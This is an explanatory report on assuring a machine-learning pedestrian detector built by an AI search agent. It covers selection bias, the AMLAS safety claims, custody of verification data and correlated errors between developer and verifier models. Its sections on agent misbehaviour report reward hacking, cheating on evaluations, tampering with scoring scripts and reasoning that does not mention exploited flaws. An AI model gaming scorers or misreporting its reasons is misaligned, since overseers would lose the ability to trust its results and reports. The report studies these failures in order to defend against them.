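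Small validation sets can mislead an agent even when it breaks no rules. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent searched for a way to predict a new AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them, with data from only six models to learn from. Over 34 candidate methods, its validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

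#### Correcting for the selection

A team that wants to rely on the internal score alone must correct for the number of candidates. Under Hoeffding's inequality, with 1,000 candidates fixed in advance and 2,000 images, the winner must score about 0.98 before the team can be 95% confident that the winner's true accuracy is above 0.93. This bound is safe but too strict to be very useful.

After each attempt, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether the new model had beaten the best so far, so that few details of the validation set could leak into its choices. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, they obtained 95% confidence intervals extending between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points either side of the score on five classification tasks. On unseen data, agents with this one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents with full scores on all eight tasks.

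The easiest correction is to test the winning model alone on images not used in the search. This works only as long as nobody uses those images to choose again, which is harder to enforce when AI agents do the development.

### What studies of search have found

Early papers on neural architecture search rarely gave enough information to check whether a published network's design was better than the alternatives. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers that introduced new search methods at three leading conferences from 2018 onwards, and none was exactly reproducible. Each lacked at least one of search code, evaluation code, a record of tuning, and random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). Most reported only the best network, apparently from a single search.

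Li and Talwalkar then gave random search a fair amount of computing time. Some earlier papers had compared their methods with only one random network, or 24. With early stopping, random search evaluated more than 700 networks in about the computing time of a leading method. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, its best run had an error of 2.85%, against the 2.89% published for ENAS, a well-known search method. Random search averaged 3.03% over ten seeds, however. Their improved version of random search averaged 2.85% at first, but 2.92% over six independent runs.

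Work from 2026 suggests that the choice of search space still matters more than the choice of search method. Jeong and colleagues found that random search and evolutionary search performed about equally well in a space built by a language model, with each winning three of six tasks. On one image task, random search reached an error of 11.28% with 160 trials in that space, against 69.10% with 1,000 trials in an earlier space defined by a grammar. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and a simple agent that always built on its best result nearly matched the best agent with a more elaborate tree search.

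The same experiments show how much a single run can overstate a method's performance. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, Jeong and colleagues report an error of 38.71% for the complete system in their main results, but an average of 45.21% over ten seeds. They note that the published run was among the best of the ten. The search stage improved significantly on the language model's starting network in three of the six repeated tasks and was slightly worse on test data in the other three.

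More search can also produce a worse network, even as validation scores improve. On a language-identification task, the first network that the model proposed had a test error of 0.32%. Over 160 rounds of search, the validation error after short training fell from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the network finally chosen had a test error of 0.85%.

Bugs can make this worse. *AIRA_2* (2026) notes that faulty code sometimes inflates a validation score, so a search that keeps the highest score will tend to keep the faults. It also cites earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions, where choosing the final entry by true test score instead of validation score would have raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured a similar loss. When an agent made several independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation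 score, it averaged the 64th percentile, while the attempts that were actually best averaged the 71st. The suggested cause, which the study did not test, is that each attempt split the data differently, so the scores weren't comparable. A team building the detector can keep its scores comparable by using the same internal test set for every trial.

#### Searching for more than accuracy

A search can score candidates on several qualities at once. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for image classifiers with high accuracy and high certified accuracy, which is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any small change to the pixels. Training for provable robustness usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so the search returned a Pareto front, a set of networks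 in which improving one quality means giving up some of the other.

Complete proofs are slow, so Kaulen and colleagues used quick, approximate proofs for the 300 trials per benchmark and complete ones only for the finalists. Their networks beat earlier published results for the same training methods in almost every case. One older method gained nearly 6% in ordinary accuracy, which suggests that researchers had dismissed it because nobody had tuned it properly. They also compared tuning on the test set, a common practice in this field, with tuning on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set always gave higher scores, so earlier papers had overestimated how well their networks generalise.

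For the detector, a Pareto front is more useful to a safety case than a single winner because someone has to choose a design from it and can explain the choice. The team might see that gaining the last half-point of accuracy would lower certified robustness by five points, and decide against it. The robustness proofs concern small pixel changes and are little evidence of how the detector performs in rain, so the team would do well to add a score for each group of pedestrians identified in the hazard analysis.

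### Reasons before the choice and explanations after it

A reason guided a choice if it existed before the result was known and a different reason could have led to a different choice. For example, "We limited the network to 20 million weights because the car's computer has to process ten frames a second" meets both conditions if somebody wrote it down before the search. An explanation written afterwards can be true and can help the next team, but it would have been just as easy to write one for any other network the search had selected.

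Agents blur this distinction because they readily write explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In separate training environments with an easily exploited flaw that rewarded wrong answers, models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases but, in most of those environments, mentioned it in fewer than 2%. The experiments used models from early 2025 and exam-style questions, not design decisions. Later models may report their reasons more fully, but an assessor would need evidence of that for the particular model that built the detector. Without it, an agent's statement that it chose a wide network for its robustness is weak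 evidence that robustness influenced the choice.

Requiring an agent to state its hypothesis before the result is known gives some protection against justifications made up afterwards. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), the agent has to state its hypothesis along with the code, before the experiment is scored. The record of each experiment holds the hypothesis, the code, the logs, the score and the earlier experiment it builds on. The agent could still write a hypothesis that played no part in its choice, but it can't fit one to the result, and a reviewer can count how often its predictions came true.

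Bertran and colleagues propose a way to test an explanation without trusting whoever wrote it. One agent compressed a successful strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (roughly, short words). A fresh agent then received the prompt and the training data, but not the original code or the validation data. It came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. With an empty prompt, it matched only the original agent's first attempt. For the 38 models that had exploited the validation data, a prompt of 128 tokens never reproduced the advantage, but the test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

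A team could do the same with the detector's log. If a fresh agent can train an equally good detector from the logged rationale, the rationale contains what mattered. If it can't, either the log omits something or the score depended on the test images. A successful test doesn't reveal why the original agent made its choice, but a safety case only has to identify which features of the design the performance depends on.

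### The three claims rewritten

Under AMLAS, the model type, parameters and process must be appropriate but need not be the best possible. A team can argue that they are appropriate without explaining the reasoning of a search program or an agent.

| AMLAS claim | Claim when a search made the choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G4.5: the type of model is appropriate | People approved the search space before the search, for reasons tied to the safety requirements, and a simple baseline in that space does not meet the requirements equally well | Dated justification of the space; baseline result |
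| G4.6: the parameters are appropriate | The chosen settings pass by more than selection among all the trials would explain, and the team knows which settings the result depends on | Complete trial record; score on unused images; repeated training; ablation |
| G4.7: the process is appropriate | The search kept to a score, budget, data access and stopping rule fixed beforehand, and did at least as well as random search with the same budget | Search plan; trial record; comparison with random search |

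#### The space and the record

Justifying the search space means giving reasons for what it includes and what it leaves out. The team might exclude networks too slow for the car's computer and include one small enough for a complete proof. Omissions are harder to see. On a fluid-flow task, Jeong and colleagues' language model filled every slot for the key layers with variants of the same operation, so the search had no meaningful choice to make. Weaker models sometimes built spaces with defective modules. A reviewer should therefore check what each slot in an agent's space lets the search change, and run every option once before approving the space.

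This justification fits naturally among the learning requirements of EASA's objective LM-02. EASA's guidance on LM-11 also lists hyperparameter tuning as a possible source of instability in learning, so an applicant that used a search should expect questions about it there too.

The trial record has to include every candidate, including those that crashed or scored badly, because the correction for selection depends on the number tried. If the agent reports only 50 of 1,000 trials, a reviewer will expect luck to add about 0.014 to the best score when it adds 0.020. Configuration management covers how to store thousands of trials so that nobody can quietly drop some. Reviewers should also check that every recorded candidate falls within the approved search space. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) points out that an agent receives these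 limits as text and can depart from them, whereas an ordinary search program cannot draw a candidate from outside its space.

#### The baseline and the ablation

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's best detector scores 0.945 on the 2,000 internal test images after 1,000 trials. Random search in the same space, with the same number of trials and scoring rule, reaches 0.943. A standard network with default settings scores 0.921. On 15,000 unused images, the agent's detector scores 0.941, which is enough to support a claim of 0.93.

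The agent beat random search by four images, which is no evidence that its judgement added anything. This helps the safety case, because if random sampling does equally well, the team doesn't need to defend the agent's reasoning and can base its argument on the search space, which people approved. If the agent had won by a wide margin, the team would want to know why, and would first check whether it had seen the test images or left the space. If the standard network had also met the requirement, the team would have a good case for using that simpler design instead.

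An ablation removes or changes one feature of the design at a time and measures the effect. Jeong and colleagues used one to separate the effect of the network's layout from that of its training settings. On the image task mentioned above, tuning only the training settings of the language model's first network reduced the error from 69.64% to 57.23%, while searching over the layout as well reduced it to 11.20%. For the detector, training five ablations and the original design with ten different seeds each would take 60 runs, a small addition to a search of 1,000. The results might show that an unusual extra layer changes the accuracy by 0.001, in which case the team could remove it and have less to explain. They might also show that halving the image resolution lowers accuracy by four points, which the vehicle's safety engineers need to know before anybody changes the camera.

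Changing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Kaulen and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness depended on complex interactions between hyperparameters, and used a statistical method to estimate how much of the variation in performance each hyperparameter accounts for. The method uses trials already run, which is another reason to keep the results of failed trials.

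### Whether human choices were ever better justified

An engineer might object that this holds automated search to a higher standard than she has had to meet. Teams often choose a network because a well-known paper used it, adjust the learning rate until the results look right and write the log afterwards. AMLAS accepts expert knowledge as a basis for choosing the type of model. Li and Talwalkar describe expert network design as ad hoc, and Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers in their field did not disclose how the researchers had tuned their models. People also come up with explanations after the fact. When Jeong and colleagues noticed that their search kept adding one kind of attention on the tiled-image task, they offered a plausible reason that they hadn't tested.

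Much of this is right. Selection optimism affects people as much as programs. An engineer who tries 60 detectors, all with a true accuracy of 0.915, can expect the best to score 0.929, most of the way to the expected best score from 1,000 detectors. An automated search with a fixed plan and a full record can be better documented than most human projects. Applying the rewritten claims to models that people chose would also make sense, and it would not weaken AMLAS.

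When an engineer picks a common type of network, she also gets what other people have learned from using it: the conditions in which it tends to fail, the conversions that break it and the verification tools that can handle it. That experience is the most valuable part of "expert knowledge", and it doesn't depend on how well she writes her log. A network newly assembled by a search may have no such history. Its test scores can be as good as those of a familiar design, but the team has less idea of where to look for failures, so it must do more work to collect verification data. The team can reduce this problem by restricting the search space to components with a known record, but should expect to lose some accuracy.

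## Keeping verification data independent of an automated developer

A search program can select a detector that did well on the internal test images only by luck. The verification data should reveal this, but they can do so only if the developer has learned nothing from them. Hawkins and colleagues want teams to hide information about the verification data from developers, as well as the images themselves. If an engineer learns that the detector missed a woman with an umbrella and adds her picture to the training data, the detector will find her, but the team still won't know whether it finds other people with umbrellas.

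A manager can do a lot to keep verification data from a human team by locking a folder and telling people not to discuss its contents. An AI agent that writes code, searches the internet and runs tests can pick up the same information in other ways, even if nobody intends it to.

### Ways around a locked folder

The agent may have been exposed to public data before the project began. If the team verifies the detector on JAAD, an open set of road-crossing videos, the agent's language model may have learned from papers that describe JAAD's difficult scenes, and the agent may start from a downloaded vision network that somebody else trained on the same videos. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their experiments. They limited what agents could learn from validation scores, but they couldn't rule out that the language model had memorised some of the data in its original training.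 They saw little sign of this, since the agents improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, but they still suggest using data collected after the language model's training ended.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that a coding agent could also download or reconstruct held-out data during a project. In that study, the researchers assembled the test data only after the agent had finished its search, so the data were never in the agent's workspace. A team building the detector could film its verification images at new crossings and keep them offline.

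In video recorded at ten frames a second, a pedestrian who is in view for two seconds appears in about 20 nearly identical images. If a script divides the images at random, most pedestrians will appear in both the development data and the verification data, and the detector can score well by recognising them. The team therefore has to divide the data by crossing and day, not by image. With 19 frames of each person, 15,000 images show only about 790 people, so they also provide far less evidence than 15,000 independent images.

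Shared storage can leak information by accident. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent read another's unfinished solution through a version-control database that both runs used. The study's remedy is to give every run a fresh copy of the code, with no other branches, earlier logs or test data on the disk. Locking the detector's verification folder won't help if the verifiers post their error report in the project's shared files, or if the code repository's history still holds deleted images.

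The scoring program can also be a weak point. If the agent's goal is to make a script print 0.93, it can improve the detector or change what the script prints. It might change the score by accident, for example by "fixing" a script that crashes on night images so that it skips them.

### The cost of trying again

Failed attempts also reveal information, and repeated attempts give a weak model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the detector's true accuracy is 0.92 and the verifiers test it on 2,000 images with a pass mark of 0.93. On average it gets 1,840 images right, with a standard deviation of about 12. It needs 1,860 to pass, which is 1.65 standard deviations above the average, so it passes about 5% of the time.

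After a failure, the agent changes something and submits the detector again. If every new version still has a true accuracy of 0.92 and makes its errors independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is

1 − 0.95^*k*

This rises from 23% after five submissions to 40% after ten and 64% after 20. An engineer who retrains the detector once a week would need almost five months to submit it 20 times, while an agent that runs 40 experiments a night could do so in one night.

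Successive versions usually share many of their errors, which lowers the chance of a pass. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is 0.8, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 19%, still nearly four times the chance for a single test.

Both figures assume that the agent learns nothing from its failures. If the verifiers send back the roughly 160 images that the detector got wrong, the agent could add them to the training data. The detector needs only 20 more correct answers to pass, so it could then reach 0.93 on the test while performing hardly any better on the road.

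AMLAS sends a team back to earlier stages when verification fails, but it sets no limit on how often the team may return with a new model. EASA recognises that a team may need a new test set after such changes. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has teams use the same test data twice, first to check the trained model and later to check the inference model. A team that counts its verification attempts should include the second check.

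### What each remedy needs

Bertran and colleagues restate a 2015 result that lets a team work out how many images it needs. Suppose the developer can learn about the hidden images only through the answers it gets after each attempt. A list of every possible sequence of answers then also covers every model that could ever come up for testing. The team can treat that list as if it had existed before the first test, and divide its accepted chance of error among the entries. For a claim that the true accuracy isn't far below the measured one, the number of images is

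*n* = ln(*M*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

where *M* is the number of different tests that could arise, *δ* is the accepted chance of error and *ε* is the margin between measured and true accuracy. The table uses *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, so that a score of 0.94 supports a claim of 0.93.

| Rule | Possible tests | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 15,000 |
| Up to 20 attempts, developers hear only "fail", testing stops at the first pass | 20 | 30,000 |
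| Up to 20 attempts, new images each time, any feedback | 20 | 30,000 per attempt, up to 600,000 in all |
| 20 attempts, developers hear "pass" or "fail", work continues after a pass | About 1 million | 84,000 |
| Up to 50 attempts, developers hear only whether the model beat the best so far, at most seven improvements | About 14 million at the seventh improvement | 110,000 |

The last row uses Bertran and colleagues' formula, which also covers errors in the other direction. All the figures rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any accuracy. When accuracy is near 0.93, a binomial version of the bound needs only about a quarter as many images, or about 3,700 for one attempt and 7,400 for 20.

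#### A budget of attempts

Limiting the number of attempts requires little extra verification data if testing stops at the first pass. Before the seventh attempt, for example, the developer has received only six "fail" results, so the seventh model can't depend on anything else about the images. Checking the inference model after a pass doubles the number of possible tests from 20 to 40, which takes about 3,500 more images.

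A team that has only 2,000 images can raise the pass mark instead. If the detector must get 1,875 right, a version with a true accuracy of 0.92 passes about 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is under 5%. This gives less protection than the table's figures, because a detector with a true accuracy of 0.929 would pass more often.

Whoever holds the images has to enforce the limit. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the researchers told the agent how many experiments it had left, but the number it ran still varied.

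#### Fresh data

With new images for each attempt, the verifiers can show the developers every mistake, and the developers can train on those images afterwards. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives two conditions for a simple calculation of this kind. The developers must freeze each candidate before anyone collects the images that will test it, and the team must divide the accepted chance of error among the candidates. Because of the second condition, each attempt in the table needs 30,000 images instead of 15,000. Few teams could collect 20 sets of that size, so fresh data suit projects that expect two or three attempts.

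#### Coarse feedback

Each doubling of the number of possible tests requires about 3,500 more test images. A yes-or-no answer at most doubles that number, but a score to three decimal places can take 1,001 values, so each such score requires about 34,500 more images. A list of the missed images gives the developer so much more information that no realistic test set would be large enough to compensate.

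Agents don't seem to need full scores. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents given one-bit feedback did as well as those that saw full scores. Small test sets still limit what a team can claim. With 5,000 images, the basic formula used in those experiments gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting even when agents saw full scores. This doesn't show that the precautions are excessive, because the software in those experiments kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and did not rely on instructions. On the five classification tasks with one-bit feedback, the gap between validation and unseen data was as large as 1.9 points, almost twice the detector's margin, though some of it is chance.

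#### Reusable holdouts

Reusable-holdout methods allow many tests on one data set by controlling what each test result reveals. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose one called REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. It compares each new version with the current one on the same examples and counts only those that exactly one version gets right. If the new version is no better, it should be the correct one in at most about half of these. The developer learns only whether the new version replaced the old one. The evidence needed for a replacement grows with the number of rounds and earlier replacements, to account for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have led to that comparison.

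Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a standard classification task, with a small language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, a program that simply kept the best scorer made 75 replacements that brought no real improvement, nearly 20% of its total. The rate was 20.7% for another common method, while REUSE made no such replacements. With 10,000 test examples, the simple program still made 71 of them.

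The false improvements barely affected the final models, which gained about seven percentage points with either method, but they made the record misleading. With 2,000 examples, the gain measured on the reused test set was too high by an average of 0.43 points for the simple program and 0.05 for REUSE. An overstatement of 0.43 points would use up almost half of the detector's one-point margin.

Suppose two versions of the detector disagree on 5% of images and the new one is one percentage point more accurate. With 20,000 images, they disagree on 1,000, and the new version is correct on about 600 of these. By Sun and colleagues' formula, that is enough evidence to replace the old version in the 20th round, after three earlier replacements. However, REUSE shows only that each version is better than the last. To claim an accuracy of 0.93, the team also has to establish the starting version's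 accuracy and add the gains that REUSE certifies.

All these calculations assume that the images are independent and that the developer learned about them only through the permitted answers. They can't correct for an agent that has read the images, trained on a public copy or changed the scoring program.

### How often agents exploit the scorer

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. METR's standard method, which counts these runs as failures, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

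METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The three estimates come from the same runs, so the different rules for counting cheating account for the difference of at least 24-fold. A detector's score would be just as hard to interpret if the agent that built the detector could access the test data.

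Studies of machine-learning engineering, which is closer to building a detector, also find high rates of reward hacking, where an agent raises a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted flaw that let them raise the public test score without making the model better on new data. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that warned the agents against such shortcuts reduced the average rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

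Some of these agents arguably did nothing wrong. In half of the runs, the instructions told them to optimise the public score and didn't mention validity, and a human engineer might have used the same patterns in the data. But the assessor has the same problem either way, because the model performs worse in service than its score suggests. In the classification task, the median gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 points for runs judged to be hacking and 0.5 points for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

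Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, studied tampering with the scoring program. Agents built on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, tried to change it in about half of their runs without being told to. None of the changes affected the result when the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy outside the workspace. The agents never tried to read the hidden test data, but scripted attacks showed that protecting the scorer doesn't prevent data leakage and blocking access to the data doesn't prevent tampering, so a team needs both protections. Protecting the scorer added about 25% to 31% to the typical running time. The rate of tampering attempts may not apply to stronger agents, because these were small models and the study counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt.

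*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, so the 57.1% and the 50% shouldn't be averaged. It also cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models in which one exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and the other, after further training with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. A team therefore can't assume that a new version of its agent will behave like the last one. Access controls are safer to rely on than instructions or a low published rate.

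### Custody of the verification data

In the procedure below, a custodian outside the development team holds the images and controls the scoring program. For a low-criticality component, a colleague with a different manager might be independent enough. A pedestrian detector that no other sensor backs up would justify a custodian from a separate organisation.

| Step | Who does it | What they log | What an assessor asks to see |
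|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film and label images at crossings that are not in the development data | Verification team | Places, dates, labelling rules, search for near-duplicates | Locations for both data sets and the results of the search |
| 2. Store the images and the scoring program where the agent has no account | Custodian | Everyone with access; a digital fingerprint of each file | The access list, and a live demonstration that the agent's login fails |
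| 3. Fix the pass mark, the number of attempts and the feedback | Custodian and safety engineer | A dated plan with the sample-size calculation | Proof that the plan is older than the first attempt |
| 4. Develop the detector in a fresh workspace | Agent, with a named engineer responsible | Files opened, refused requests, downloads, pretrained networks | Refused requests and downloads, with explanations |
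| 5. Declare the detector ready and freeze it | Responsible engineer | The model's fingerprint and the time | The same fingerprint on the model in the car |
| 6. Score the frozen model with the protected program | Custodian | Attempt number, score, answer sent back | Every attempt, including failures |
| 7. After a failure, send only the agreed answer | Custodian | Everything disclosed, and to whom | Messages between the custodian and the developers |
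| 8. Retire the images after a pass and the inference-model check, or when the attempts run out | Custodian | Date and reason | Proof that any later test used new images |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anybody alters the file. If somebody on the development side sees some of the hidden images, the custodian has to remove those images from the test and replace them, because locking the folder again doesn't restore their independence.

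The custodian's log will have at most 20 test entries, so an assessor can read all of it. The agent's file log may have many thousands, so the team needs a rule for deciding which entries matter. The team can use the rule from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering agents. The benchmark's auditors count an exploit attempt only when its purpose is clear from the agent's commands, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. They include attempts that the agent later reversed or the system blocked. AI reviewers read every run, people check each finding, and the published audit lists the borderline cases that the auditors excluded.

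A mismatch between the agent's reported score and the custodian's score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. In Atinafu and Cohen's control runs, in which the agent changed nothing, the two scores disagreed in 11 of 240 cases when the scorer was unprotected.

An assessor can also rerun the frozen detector on the custodian's machine and compare the result with the internal test score. The comparison should use representative hidden images, not the deliberately difficult ones. A detector that scores 0.945 on internal images and 0.941 on hidden ones raises no concern, but a drop to 0.90 would suggest leakage, a poor match between the two data sets or too much tuning against the internal images. If the custodian uses an AI agent to label the hidden images, the comparison could miss errors that this agent shares with the agent that built the detector.

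## Verification when one AI model family both builds and tests

A custodian can lock away the detector's test images to stop information from passing between the developer and the verifier during the project. The test result can still be misleading if both agents run on the same language model, because they may make the same mistakes without sharing any information.

### What independence means in the standards

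DO-178C's glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it, or when a tool does the equivalent work. Applicants must satisfy with independence 30 of the 71 objectives for level A software, but only 2 of the 26 for level D.

The annex to EASA's concept paper has three definitions, for three contexts.

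| Context | Meaning of independence | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Separation of responsibilities that secures an objective evaluation | The author of the 5-pixel requirement is not the only one who validates it |
| Safety assessment | A concept that makes it less likely that functions fail from a common error or that one failure sets off another | A radar that doesn't miss the same people as the camera |
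| Data management | Two data sets share no data and are statistically independent to a certain level | Verification images come from other crossings on other days |

The assurance definition of independence, which is almost identical to DO-178C's, concerns who does the work, while the safety assessment definition concerns whether two things go wrong together. Engineers checking each other's work seldom had to distinguish the two meanings, because they expected a different person to make different mistakes.

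That expectation is the usual reason for using separate people. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, describes independent verification as a way to remove biases that developers unintentionally overlook. An engineer who misreads a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in the test, while a colleague who starts from the requirement has a fair chance of reading it correctly. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an unofficial paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a EUROCAE and RTCA user group, applies the same reasoning to development tools. For the two most demanding levels of tool qualification, the people who write a tool's verification cases should not be the people who developed the tool.

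### One model in two roles

Suppose the manufacturer uses one copy of a language model as the developer and another as the verifier. The copies have separate accounts and instructions, different managers oversee them, and the verifier never sees the developer's code. This arrangement meets the assurance definition of independence about as well as two human engineers would. But both copies have the same weights, so they tend to fill the gaps in a requirement in the same way.

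The detector must place each person within 5 pixels, and the data requirements specify that labels mark the edge of the person nearest the road. Suppose both copies assume that the 5-pixel limit applies to the centre of the box around the person. A box that is 10 pixels too wide on each side has its centre in the right place, so the developer's code and the verifier's test both accept it. But the edge nearest the road is 10 pixels out, which is 50 centimetres at 50 metres.

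### How many faults get through

Suppose development introduces 100 faults and the verifier misses 10% of them at random, so ten get through. Now suppose 40 of the faults come from a misconception the verifier shares. It misses all 40, plus 10% of the other 60, so 46 get through.

In general, if development introduces *N* faults, a share *s* of them come from shared misconceptions, and the verifier misses a share *m* of the rest, the number that get through is

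*N*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

| Share of faults from shared misconceptions | Faults through if the verifier misses 10% of the rest | Faults through if it misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 19 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 28 | 24 |
| 40% | 46 | 43 |

In the bottom row, making the verifier twice as careful would catch only three of the missed faults. Adding a second verifier from the same model family would catch about five, because it would find most of the six random misses but none of the 40 caused by the shared misconception. A second verifier that is no more careful but doesn't share the misconception would leave only about five faults undetected in total.

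The shared faults are also hard to notice from inside the project. The verifier catches 54% of the developer's faults, but if a colleague tests it by planting 20 ordinary faults, it will find about 18, which suggests that it catches 90%.

The figure of 40 is illustrative. Nobody has measured this share for safety verification by agents, but several experiments show that the effect exists and give some idea of its size.

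### Evidence that errors are shared

#### Programs written separately by people

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The gain depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-interception program from one specification, and every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

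Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers could fail on the same parts of the problem without copying from each other, because some parts were harder than others. Suppose two verifiers work separately and each misses 10% of faults on average. If every fault is equally hard to find, 1% of faults get past both. If half the faults are so easy that neither verifier misses them, and each misses 20% of the hard half, 2% get past both.

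#### Language models that choose the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another 12,032. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

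Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2.2 percentage points in the smaller group and 6.6 in the larger. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points in the larger group. These differences are small compared with the overall agreement, so most of the agreement also occurs between models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which is a problem for a team that wants two good verifiers. One pair, from Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

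The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are tempting and two unrelated models might both choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On its scale, 0 means that a pair shares no more wrong answers than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

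Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They had 38 models each answer 100 open-ended prompts about 50 times, then measured similarity by compressing pairs of answers into one file, which is smaller when the answers share more patterns. After removing the effect of character frequencies, they compared this similarity with shared errors on ten separate benchmarks. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the error scale and the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared errors, with averages of 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant.

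The relationship is fairly weak for any individual pair (rank correlation −0.216, 95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The models answered without tools or surrounding software, so the result may differ for agents.

Nearly all models seem to share a few errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these cases, but a team that asked all 37 models to vote would have no way to tell whether the models or the key was wrong.

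#### Models that judge their own output

A verifier often has to grade work, for example by judging whether a box is close enough to a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge, treating its answers as correct, and compared its grades with the real ones. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and several overrated models from their own company by a clear margin.

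A judge can inflate a model's grade without favouring the model. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its judge would answer 90 correctly. They give the same wrong answer to six questions, which the judge marks as right. The judge also marks three of the model's correct answers as wrong because it would have answered those questions incorrectly. The model's grade is therefore 83 instead of 80.

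Models can also favour their own output when they evaluate it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that GPT-4, without any special training, distinguished its own summaries from those written by other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy. Training models to recognise their own writing better increased their preference for it in proportion. The models date from 2023, and judging a summary depends more on taste than judging a bounding box does. A team can also avoid much of this risk by having the verifier compare numbers with a fixed limit, which leaves little room for preference.

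#### Tests that repeat the code's bugs

The closest evidence on using one model family as both developer and verifier comes from ordinary software. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models to solve programming tasks from three benchmarks, ten times each. They kept the programs that ran but gave wrong results, dropped those whose faults were easy to expose, and asked the model that had written each remaining program to write tests for it. Tests written in the same session as the code caught 14% of the faulty programs, compared with 25% for tests written in a new session from the task description alone.

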